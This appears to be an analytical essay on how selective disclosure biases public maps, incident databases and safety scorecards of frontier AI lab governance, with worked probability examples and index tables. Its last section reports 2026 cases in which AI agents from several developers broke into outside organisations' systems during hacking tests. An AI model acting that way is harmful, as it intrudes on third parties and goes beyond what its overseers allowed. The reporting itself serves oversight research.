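# How Opacity Biases Public Maps of Frontier AI Lab Governance

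## Public maps of AI lab governance and how evidence reaches them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies must repeatedly decide whether to start or continue a training run, whether to let their own staff use a new model, and whether to sell it. Researchers, legislators, journalists and investors want to know who makes these decisions and who could stop them. Almost none of these people can observe the decisions directly, so they make diagrams, scorecards and trackers from what the developers publish and what reporters, courts and regulators reveal. A public map is any such account of a developer's governance, built from evidence outsiders can see.

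Public maps of AI lab governance rely on a biased sample of evidence. If a developer's model breaks into another company's servers, a map will probably include the break-in, but it probably won't include routine approvals, which are far more common. So before trusting a map, a reader needs to know what its maker was trying to show and how each piece of evidence reached them.

### What belongs on the map

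Mappers care about training, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems, whether or not the company ever releases it. External deployment means making the model available to customers or the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the company's process into nearly the same stages, with research in place of training and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

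For each activity, the mapper wants to know who can approve, delay or halt it, and what information that person receives beforehand. The information matters as much as the power, because a director with the right to stop a launch can't do so if they learn of it only after it happens.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) and later work, Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology treats accidents as failures of control, whereas older methods looked for a chain of broken parts. Her central diagram, the control structure, fits this problem well. It shows the people and bodies that can direct or stop an activity, the orders they can give, and the information that comes back to them. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes a controller that sends orders ("control actions") to a process and gets feedback from it. The controller also has a "process model", a set of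 beliefs about the state of the process, which good feedback keeps accurate. Orders run down the page and feedback runs up, so height shows authority. A unit in the middle can both give and receive orders. In the handbook's aviation example, the aircraft's automation commands the physical systems and takes commands from the flight crew.

In an invented example, a company is about to launch a model. A safety team tests it and writes up the results for an executive, who decides whether to launch it. A board that meets every three months oversees the executive.

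| Body | Orders it can give | Information it gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety team | None; it can only recommend | Test results, at first hand |
| Executive | Launch, delay, cancel | The safety team's write-up |
| Board | Overrule or dismiss the executive | The executive's quarterly summary |

Leveson and Thomas point out that just drawing such a diagram can expose orders coming from someone who lacks the information to choose them well, or information going to someone who can't act on it. This small company has both faults. The board has the power to act but knows only what the executive passes on, possibly three months late, and the safety team, which knows the most, has no such power. If the executive launched over the team's objection and left the objection out of the summary, the board would go on believing that the tests had gone fine.

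The handbook also warns that a control structure "does not assume obedience". An arrow on the diagram means that a channel exists, not that anyone used it last month or that the person at the other end did as told. An outside mapper therefore has to find out both the design (who *may* stop a launch) and the operation (who *did*, how often, and on what information). A mapper can get a good part of the design from documents, but evidence about the individual decisions that make up the operation is much harder to find.

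Other researchers have applied Leveson's method to AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses it to analyse loss of control over AI systems, including cases caused by governance or organisational structure. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) models AI governance as a control structure using algorithm registers, which are public lists of the algorithms that organisations use. But the engineers who developed the method had access to the systems they were analysing. Leveson and Thomas remark that the analysis is easier when nobody has intentionally left relevant information out of the diagram, and a public mapper usually starts from a diagram with such gaps.

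### Who controls each kind of evidence

Most of the evidence comes from the developers. It includes safety frameworks (published policies on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or halts), technical reports on particular models, and blog posts. The company chooses the subject, date and wording, and a single word can affect what a mapper can justifiably show. For example, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A mapper can put both bodies on the diagram but can't tell from this wording whether the advisory group sees every case or only some.

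Outsiders also can't always check the figures companies publish. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI published its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but the values come from internal code and third parties can't verify them.

In a survey, the researcher writes the questions and the company decides whether to answer. Five of nine companies returned the questionnaire for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices.

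Filings with a securities regulator are more useful for mapping governance, because the law sets many of the topics and a company that lies in one can face legal liability. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), submitted on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, specifies who elects the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. The cover page carries the standard notice that no regulator has vouched for the filing's accuracy, and Anthropic can still amend the text. The filing is strong evidence about control at the top of the company, but knowing who elects the board isn't enough to determine who can delay a model's release for another week of tests.

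Court exhibits can show in more detail how a company made a particular decision. They are emails, minutes and sworn testimony that one side in a lawsuit forces the other to provide, not documents the company wrote for the public. But they become available only if there is a lawsuit, they cover only what the litigants choose to request, and a judge can seal them.

Reporters depend on sources who choose what to tell them, and on editors who choose what to run and are known to favor conflict. Journalism can also look more independent than it is. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) is a Reuters story about Anthropic's governance. It usefully names the two current members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, but its main source is the same S-1, and Anthropic declined to comment. InfoCom relayed the news site TechCrunch's reporting on what OpenAI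 and Anthropic had said about themselves. A mapper who treats each retelling as new confirmation counts one company statement several times.

Incident records are a step further removed from the labs. The AI Incident Database, one of the largest, collects media reports through a public web form, and volunteers and staff editors sort them into incidents. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from it. Since 2023 the editors have tried to add official responses from the companies that built or used the system, but only 5.8% of new incidents have one. The typical entry therefore contains press coverage without the developer's account of what happened.

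### From event to map entry

An event inside a developer has to pass several filters before it appears on a public map. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) describes the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure and reporting, capture, and a final check that the report falls within the database's scope. The paper applies this funnel to incidents, meaning harms that involve an AI system, so using it for decisions extends the paper's work and takes some adjusting.

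Suppose that an executive lets staff use a new model before the safety team has finished one of its tests.

Somebody has to notice an event before evidence of it can reach a public map. This is obvious for harms, but it also applies to decisions, because many are made by default. For example, if a test runs late and nobody moves the start date, staff get the model before the test is finished. This has the same effect as granting a waiver, but nobody remembers making that decision.

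Next, someone has to recognise it as relevant. Mengesha and colleagues use the term attribution for the step where people see a harm and realise that an AI system failed. For a decision, someone has to realise that what looks like a scheduling matter is a governance matter. For example, "The evaluation moved to next week" can be an exception to a safety policy, though it doesn't sound like one.

Then there has to be a *record* that survives, such as minutes, a ticket or an email. A nod in the corridor ends here.

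The record has to reach someone who will *disclose* it. Most routine decisions are probably lost at this step. These are ordinary approvals, waivers, threshold judgments or delays made without public conflict. Legal reporting duties offer limited help. As Mengesha and colleagues describe the rules in May 2026, the EU's AI Act sends reports of serious incidents to authorities that have no mandate to publish them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (in force from 2027) cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events, and neither requires public disclosure. An early approval that harms nobody does not trigger a report under any of these laws.

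Whoever compiles the map then has to *capture* what is now public, and compilers miss things. The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, and 123 named people had sent 4,932 of them. They found that most contributors send in articles they happen to come across. A waiver that a developer mentions halfway through a long technical document is legally public, but it may be years before anyone notices it. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor has a different problem. Its software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it can record a follow-up story a week later as a second incident.

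Last, the compiler has to *code* it, which means deciding whether it fits and under what heading. Incidents and decisions differ most at this filter. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm. An approval after which nothing goes wrong doesn't meet that definition, so it can't enter the database, however public it becomes. A map of governance needs a different codebook that includes such decisions.

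Coding choices can swamp everything that came before. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases of chatbots encouraging suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage it. For 2024 they found two entries and a harm count of two. For 2025 they found twelve entries and a harm count somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries account for nearly all of that jump, because each describes a broad pattern instead of a single case, and one of the two rests on OpenAI's own statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal ideation. (Equal faults can leave very unequal records when one company publishes its numbers and another doesn't.)

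Governance events are similarly hard to code. According to InfoCom, OpenAI presents its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models as safety and security work that made it lose ground to competitors. TechCrunch links the pause to a series of security incidents. A coder could record it as a control that worked or as a failure that forced the company to act. Anthropic stated that it had delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks and that the decision was unrelated to any security incident. A coder can enter the length and the stated reason directly in the map, but neither shows who ordered the delay, which is the most important field in a control structure.

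### The inclusion probability

The inclusion probability is the chance that a given decision or fault ends up in the public map. Since an event has to survive every filter, it is a product:

P(in the map) = P(noticed) × P(recognised | noticed) × P(recorded | recognised) × P(disclosed | recorded) × P(captured | disclosed) × P(coded | captured)

The upright bar means "given that", so each factor is the chance that an event passes one filter after passing the earlier ones. This is the chain rule of probability, which doesn't require the steps to be independent. The factors still need care because they may differ by type of event. For a waiver, P(captured | disclosed) is the chance that a compiler finds a disclosed waiver, which may be very different from the chance of finding a disclosed disaster.

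Mengesha and colleagues write that the biases along the funnel "compound multiplicatively", and they sort incidents into high, moderate and low inclusion probability without attaching numbers. Their example of high probability is a chatbot in the United States whose shocking output goes viral. Their example of low probability is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes and is eventually replaced without anyone identifying the pattern.

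To see what the multiplication does, compare a well-publicised failure, in which a model under test breaks into an outside company's systems, with the quiet approval above. **All the numbers in this table are invented.**

| Filter | Publicised failure | Quiet approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticed | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Recognised as relevant | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Recorded | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Disclosed | 0.90 | 0.03 |
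| Captured | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Coded | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| **Inclusion probability** | **0.69** | **0.003** |

The failure has roughly a two-in-three chance of reaching the map, compared with about one in 300 for the approval. Only one of the approval's six factors looks very low on its own, and the other five are middling.

If the company has 2 such failures and 300 such approvals in a year, the map will on average include 1.4 failures and 1.0 approvals. A reader would conclude that the company has frequent crises and rarely approves anything in the normal way, when approvals outnumbered failures by 150 to 1.

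The product can't be larger than its smallest factor. Even if compilers captured and coded all the public evidence, the approval's chance of reaching the map would rise from 0.3% to only 1.1%, because 97% of recorded approvals are never made public.

Incident reporting offers one real comparison for a gap of this size. Using OpenAI's published rates and general usage figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that in 2025 chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm in about 4 million conversations with US users. The AI Incident Database has twelve corresponding entries. The estimate is rough because it applies ChatGPT's rates to every other chatbot, and no incident database sets out to list individual conversations. The ratio of twelve to 4 million therefore shouldn't be used as an inclusion probability for governance. But the comparison shows that a public record can miss nearly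 everything, and that detecting the loss requires an estimate of the total from another source. Developers usually don't disclose that total for their internal decisions.

### Three ways to be missing

A map with gaps may still be a good map, depending on why the gaps are there. Statisticians, following work by Donald Rubin in the 1970s, distinguish three cases. The examples here, also invented, all concern launch reviews, and the mapper wants to know how often an executive overrides the safety team.

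Data are *missing completely at random* when their absence is unrelated to anything of interest. For example, a hard drive failure might delete a random tenth of the files someone has compiled for a map. The map would then contain less evidence, but its proportions would stay right apart from some noise.

Data are *missing at random* when their absence depends on something the mapper can see, and on nothing else that matters. Suppose developers A and B each hold 100 reviews. A publishes 80 and B publishes 20, and neither considers the outcomes when choosing which to publish. A's executives override the safety team in 10% of cases and B's in 30%. The public record then contains 14 overrides in 100 reviews (8 from A and 6 from B), while the true rate across both companies is 20%. The raw figure is too low because A is overrepresented. The mapper can see which company each review came from,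 and so can correct the error by calculating each company's rate and weighting the two equally, which gives 20%.

Data are *missing not at random* when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. For example, a developer might hold 100 reviews, and the executive followed the safety team in 80 of them and overrode it in 20. If the company publishes half of the reviews without an override and 1 in 20 of those with one, the public sees 40 of the first kind and one of the second. The override rate then appears to be 2.4%, when it is actually 20%. Sorting the reviews by company won't correct this, because there is only one company. Sorting by date or by model won't either, if the company withheld overrides to the same degree throughout.

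More documents of the same kind don't help, and this is the part that people find hard to believe. Write *q* for the true share of overrides, *a* for the chance that an override becomes public, and *b* for the chance that a harmonious review does. The share of overrides in the public record is

*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*)

The formula doesn't include the number of documents. If the company doubles its output by publishing all 80 harmonious reviews and 2 of the overrides, *a* and *b* both double, the factor of two cancels, and overrides still make up 2.4% of the published reviews. The mapper now has 82 reviews instead of 41, so the margin of error shrinks, but the estimate is still wrong.

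The mapper also cannot detect the problem from the documents alone. An honest company with very few overrides would show one override in 41 reviews, but so would a company with overrides in 20% of its reviews if it were ten times likelier to publish the reviews without an override.

Mengesha and colleagues partly work around this problem for incidents by comparing two periods instead of trusting either count. They reason that a stable bias cancels out as long as the method of measurement stays fixed. That condition is hard to meet for governance because developers' disclosure habits change. For example, the number of known facts about Anthropic's board jumped on 26 October 2026 because of a plan to sell shares.

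Evidence whose release the company doesn't control, such as court exhibits or former employees' accounts, would distinguish the honest company from the selective one. It might well reveal overrides that the published reviews left out. But mappers can't simply combine it with those reviews, because lawsuits and leaks tend to start with a dispute, and a mapper who relied on them alone would probably overestimate the rate of overrides.

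## Why disclosure raises governance grades

Scorecards grade companies on published evidence, so a difference in what two companies publish can look like a difference in how well they are run. A developer that releases its safety framework, describes its tests and answers questionnaires gives graders plenty of evidence to credit. A developer that does the same work privately might get the same grade as one that does none of it.

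The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies since November 2024. The Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026.

### How the index produces a grade

Staff at the institute fill in grading sheets with what they found about each company under 37 indicators. The indicators fall into six domains:

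- Risk Assessment: how the company tested its flagship model for dangerous capabilities
- Current Harms: safety benchmarks, protection of users, incidents and military use
- Safety Frameworks: the content of the company's published framework
- Existential Safety: plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- Governance & Accountability: legal structure and whistleblowing
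- Information Sharing: openness about models and risks, voluntary commitments and policy positions

Seven outside experts, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then read the sheets. Each reviewer grades the domains that match their expertise and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much weight a reviewer gave to an indicator such as the whistleblowing policy.

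| Developer | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
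| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Scores are rounded down to letter grades. A B- is worth 2.7 and a C+ 2.3, so Anthropic's 2.66 appears as a C+ although it is 0.04 short of a B-. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the results table but a C+ in the accompanying text.

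The staff used companies' own documents rather than secondary reporting wherever they could, and added the answers to a 35-question survey. The five companies that returned the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) are also the top five in the ranking. If answering were unrelated to rank, this would happen by chance once in 126 times. However, Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. Better-run companies may be more willing to answer. Answering may also raise a company's grade, and must do so to some extent, because responding to the survey is one of the 37 indicators.

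The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it "difficult to distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". It can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also picked indicators for which evidence exists, so its index leaves out some practices that it considers critical, such as spending on security for model weights (the files that contain a trained model).

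### Sorting the 37 indicators

One way to see how far the index depends on publication is to consider how reviewers could grade a company that publishes nothing, answers nothing and signs nothing. An indicator needs publication if reviewers would have no ordinary way to credit the company on it. It is testable if an outsider could still measure what it covers by using the product. It is mixed if part of the evidence could come from elsewhere, such as court files, government contracts or grant recipients. This rule ignores leaks, because almost anything can leak.

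| Domain | Needs publication (22) | Testable from outside (6) | Mixed (9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk Assessment | Dangerous-capability tests; elicitation; human uplift trials; independent review of tests; external testing before release | None | Bug bounties |
| Current Harms | None | Four safety benchmarks; safeguards against fine-tuning; watermarking | User privacy; safety incidents; military use |
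| Safety Frameworks | Risk identification; risk analysis; risk treatment; risk governance | None | None |
| Existential Safety | Strategy; internal monitoring; technical research | None | Support for outside research |
| Governance & Accountability | Transparency of whistleblowing policy; quality of whistleblowing policy | None | Company structure; whistleblowing track record |
| Information Sharing | System prompts; behaviour specifications; G7 report; EU code of practice; Seoul commitments; survey response; superintelligence statement; statements on extreme risk | None | Incident reporting; policy engagement |

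(Elicitation means the methods testers use to bring out everything a model can do. An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task.)

By this count, a company can score on 22 of the 37 indicators only by publishing, answering or signing something. Some of these placements are arguable. An employee could leak a whistleblowing policy, a government tester could publish its own findings, and outsiders can run uplift trials, as Panoplia Laboratories did with models including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Moving these three indicators to the mixed column would leave 19. Reviewers choose their own weights, so the 22 indicators may not make up 59% of the grade.

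All six testable indicators are in Current Harms. They measure how a model behaves and provide no information about who can stop a launch. Publishing more doesn't always help a company, since a fuller record can lower its grade on the safety-incidents indicator.

In the Risk Assessment sheets, the entries on dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral mostly read "Not Mentioned". All three got an F in this domain, which the grading scale defines as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." That may well be accurate for all three, but a company that had run every test and kept the results private would have had the same entries, and a reviewer who followed the scale would have had little choice but to give it an F.

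The institute tries to correct for one reason companies disclose little by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. China requires companies to file information about their algorithms and carry out security assessments before deployment, so a Chinese developer may have less reason to make voluntary public promises. These rules don't improve the Risk Assessment grades, however, because the institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks.

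### Taking out Information Sharing

One check is to drop the only domain explicitly about disclosure. The two "from letters" columns in the next table average the letter grades using their standard values (B+ is 3.3, C- is 1.7, F is 0).

| Developer | Published score | From letters, all six domains | From letters, without Information Sharing | From published score, without Information Sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
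| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.40 | 2.45–2.53 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.98 | 2.14–2.20 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.80 | 1.81–1.87 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.24–1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.78–0.84 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.52–0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.36–0.42 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.20–0.26 |

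Averages calculated from letter grades are too low because the letters round scores down. The error is largest for an F, which can stand for any score up to just under 0.7. The last column avoids most of this error by using the published score, which is the average of six domain scores. Multiplying it by six gives their total, and subtracting the Information Sharing score and dividing by five gives the average of the other domains. For Anthropic, the total is 15.96, and its B+ in Information Sharing stands for a score from 3.3 to just under 3.7. Its average in the other five domains is therefore between (15.96 − 3.7) / 5 = 2.45 and (15.96 − 3.3) / 5 = 2.53.

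The top four keep their order under either method. Alibaba Cloud moves above Z.ai when the letter grades are averaged, but this also happens with all six domains included, so the change comes from rounding.

Dropping the Information Sharing domain leaves most of the ranking's dependence on disclosure in place. Apart from Current Harms, the remaining domains are Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety and Governance. Of the 18 indicators in these four domains, 14 require labs to publish information, and outsiders can't test any of the 18.

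The Current Harms grades alone are a better check. Anthropic still comes first, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied behind it. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud get a C- and Meta gets a D-, so Meta drops from fourth place to a tie for sixth with DeepSeek. These grades are consistent with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud losing marks elsewhere because they publish little, but also with their models behaving reasonably well and their governance really being weak.

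### Two unknowns in one score

A small model shows why. Let *p* be the share of good governance practices that a developer follows, and *d* the share of those practices that it discloses. The credit a grader can see is then

*V* = *p* × *d*

Suppose that developer A follows 60% of good practices and discloses 90% of what it does. Its visible score is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, or 54 out of 100. Developer B follows 80% and discloses 30%, so its visible score is 24. A gets more than twice B's score, although B is the better-governed company. (These figures are invented.)

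The grader sees only *V*. A score of 54 could also come from a developer that follows 90% of good practices and discloses 60% of those, or from one that follows 54% and discloses all of them. Statisticians call this an identification problem because even perfect knowledge of *V* wouldn't determine *p*.

Since *d* can't exceed 100%, the scores imply that A follows at least 54% of good practices and B at least 24%. Either company could still follow more of them than the other. These minimums hold only if the companies tell the truth, because a company that claims practices it doesn't follow can push *V* above *p*.

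A has better practices than B only if the ratio of their visible scores is larger than the ratio of their disclosure rates. In this example, the score ratio is 54/24 = 2.25 and the disclosure ratio is 90/30 = 3, so the ranking is wrong. The wider the lead in visible score, the larger the difference in disclosure needed to reverse it. The safety index's scores aren't products of two percentages, so the formula doesn't apply to them exactly, but the same reasoning suggests much less confidence in OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind than in Anthropic's lead of 2.33 over Mistral.

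### An index that measures only transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) avoids the problem by presenting its scores only as a measure of what developers disclose about their foundation models. A foundation model is a large model that companies build many products on. The index has 100 indicators worth one point each: 34 on the resources that went into the model (such as data, computing power and money), 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

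Seven of the 13 companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company then saw its provisional score and could correct or add to the record. This raised scores by 9.71 points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Such gains are mostly legitimate in a transparency index, because a company that discloses more has become more transparent, but they would be alarming in a safety ranking if a few weeks of emails and meetings could produce them.

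Scores range from 14 (xAI and Midjourney) to 95 (IBM), with a mean of 40.69. Anthropic scores 46, although one passage of the paper lists 43. Google scores 41 and OpenAI 35.

The mean score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell 17 points. The fall reflects changes in both the companies and the test. Only 9 of the 100 indicators are the same as in 2024. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones, derived the other 36 from old ones and deliberately made several harder to satisfy. Still, part of the fall surely reflects a real decline in disclosure. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but no longer does, and the number of companies willing to submit a report fell from 14 to 7.

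IBM has the highest score on this index by a wide margin. Its points include credit for naming its sources of licensed data and for disclosing its water use and the cost of building its model (about $10 million). These facts are useful, but they don't show whether anyone at IBM could stop a dangerous release, so IBM's lead doesn't establish that it is the safest developer. Only three of the 100 indicators are in the index's accountability group, and one of those gives a point for disclosing a whistleblower protection policy.

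The totals are misleading even as a measure of openness about risk. OpenAI satisfies 60% of the risk indicators and Google satisfies 20%, yet Google's total is six points higher. OpenAI earns at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model, which lowers its total.

Calculating *d*, the share of a company's own governance practices that it makes public, requires a list of all those practices, including the private ones. The transparency index gives the share of 100 fixed questions that a company answers, and most of those questions are not about governance practices. Dividing the safety grades by the index therefore wouldn't remove the effect of *d*.

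### Developers of open models

Developers that let anyone download their model weights, such as Mistral, can also object that the safety index's framework suits companies that keep their models on their own servers. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so an open developer will struggle on the fine-tuning indicator whatever it does. Publishing a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) matters less when customers run the model with their own. Outsiders can also examine downloadable weights directly, but none of the 37 indicators is designed for this kind of openness.

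The objection is partly right about those indicators, but it can't explain why Mistral came last. An open developer can publish a safety framework, explain who approves a release and protect whistleblowers just as a closed one can. Wan and colleagues class Alibaba and DeepSeek as open developers, and both got higher grades than Mistral in Current Harms. The transparency index doesn't class Mistral as open, because the researchers chose Medium 3 as its flagship model, and that model was available only through the company's interface. Mistral satisfied none of the 34 indicators on the resources used to build the model.

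### When publication is good governance

Disclosure can distort a measurement of governance practice, but it can also be part of the practice being measured. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. Where that duty applies, a developer that doesn't publish them has broken a rule, and its governance grade should fall.

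Publication also lets outsiders check a company's commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development if their models came close to agreed danger limits. They could do so because the promises were public. DeepSeek has never published a safety framework, so reviewers cannot check whether it has weakened one.

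Disclosure may also go with better practice. To fill in a transparency report, a company has to collect information from several teams and have someone approve its release. Wan and colleagues say some companies set up internal processes for this in 2024. A company that has never written down who approves a launch might discover the gap when an outsider asks.

There is also an economic argument for suspecting silent companies, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out in 1981. Suppose buyers assume a silent seller's goods are average. Sellers with better goods then gain by proving it. Their disclosure lowers the average among those who remain silent, so the next-best sellers disclose too, and the process continues until only the worst are silent. Applied to AI developers, the argument implies that readers should treat silence as bad news.

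The argument assumes that companies can disclose information at little risk to themselves and be believed, but AI developers often can't do either. The Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies tell it. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies could increase their liability by reporting risks. They also note that the five members of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) in their index all ranked in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a low rank but have little to gain from a high one. If they are right, these companies disclose only enough to avoid a low rank, and a well-run company may stay silent on many points.

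The safety index's grades allow a weak test of the link. Across the nine companies, the letter grades for Information Sharing and Current Harms have a correlation of 0.79. This gives some support to the view that open companies also behave better, since most of the indicators in Current Harms are testable. The correlation between Information Sharing and Safety Frameworks, where every indicator needs publication, is 0.93. A shared dependence on publication would produce this kind of difference, but with nine companies it could easily be chance. The same reviewers may also have let their impression of a company in one domain affect its grades in another.

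Whistleblowing provides a more direct comparison, because the index grades both the policy and the track record. The policies scored reasonably well, but reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud didn't match them. Meta was the clearest case, because its policy scored reasonably well while the company was enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. So, at least for these companies, a decent policy is poor evidence that employees can speak freely.

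Better evidence would need a measure of practice that companies can't shape by choosing what to publish. Illinois's SB 315 may provide one. Starting in 2028 at the earliest, large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year and give the auditor unredacted versions of everything they publish under the law. The auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied with its obligations. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Researchers could then check whether companies with high disclosure grades in 2026 and 2027 did better in their first audits. They could also look at companies that hadn't disclosed their practices until the law required it. If those companies were as well run as the ones that had disclosed voluntarily, their earlier lack of disclosure was a poor reason for a low grade.

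Even these audits would leave room for error, because they check a developer against its legal obligations, which centre on the developer's own framework. A company with vague promises will therefore find it easier to pass than one with strict promises.

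## Why disclosure adds faults to a developer's record

Publishing more tends to raise a developer's governance grade, but it also gives outsiders more faults to count. A developer that searches hard for its own mistakes and publishes them can have a longer list of known faults than a careless competitor that does neither.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Two developers each have 100 faults (failures of a model or the controls around it) in a year. They differ only in how many they detect and how many of those they publish.

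| Step | Developer A | Developer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faults that occur | 100 | 100 |
| Faults the developer detects | 80 (80%) | 40 (40%) |
| Faults it publishes | 40 (half of those) | 4 (a tenth of those) |
| Faults that compilers capture | 32 (80% of those) | 3.2 (80% of those) |

Developer A has ten times as many entries as developer B because it detects twice the share of its faults and publishes five times the share of those it detects. B would need 1,000 faults to get as many entries as A gets from 100.

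Ranking companies by these entries also gives A an incentive to publish less rather than fix faults. If A's managers halve the number of faults, its entries fall from 32 to 16. If they fix nothing but publish only a tenth of the faults they detect, which is B's rate, the entries fall to 6.4.

### The test incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. An Israeli start-up called Irregular ran the tests in many of these cases. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that Irregular told Reuters Meta's case came from the "exact same" problem as Anthropic's. Irregular later said that Google's case matched the earlier ones too. A person familiar with the matter told Griffin and Metz the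 same about one OpenAI case, according to *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. So four developers had similar faults at around the same time, but the public learned of them in very different ways.

| Case | When it happened | How it came to light | First public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face reported an attack, and OpenAI tied it to its own models | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
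| OpenAI: an unnamed website | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI, 4 August |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Anthropic reviewed its old test runs | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Anthropic: a fourth incident | January | Anthropic searched more transcripts in August | Anthropic, in a follow-up post |
| Anthropic: a UK government test | Not stated | The UK AI Security Institute was running the test | The institute, 4 August |
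| Meta: an unnamed company | Not stated | Irregular told Meta | The Information, 5 August; Meta, later that day |
| Google: three companies | May | Irregular told Google at the end of July | The Wall Street Journal, with Google's confirmation, 18 September |

The first case to become public was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported an attack by an autonomous AI agent, and five days later OpenAI said that its models were responsible, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* describes. During those five days, a mapper could have recorded the incident but had no statement from either company attributing it to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) noted that on 24 July neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack.

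OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, with Irregular taking part, and Anthropic urged other developers to do the same. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Irregular told Google about the May incidents after learning of the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face's blog post therefore helped reveal faults at other companies, the oldest from January, and without it much of the table might still be blank. According to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure told Anthropic they hadn't noticed the activity, so they couldn't have reported it themselves.

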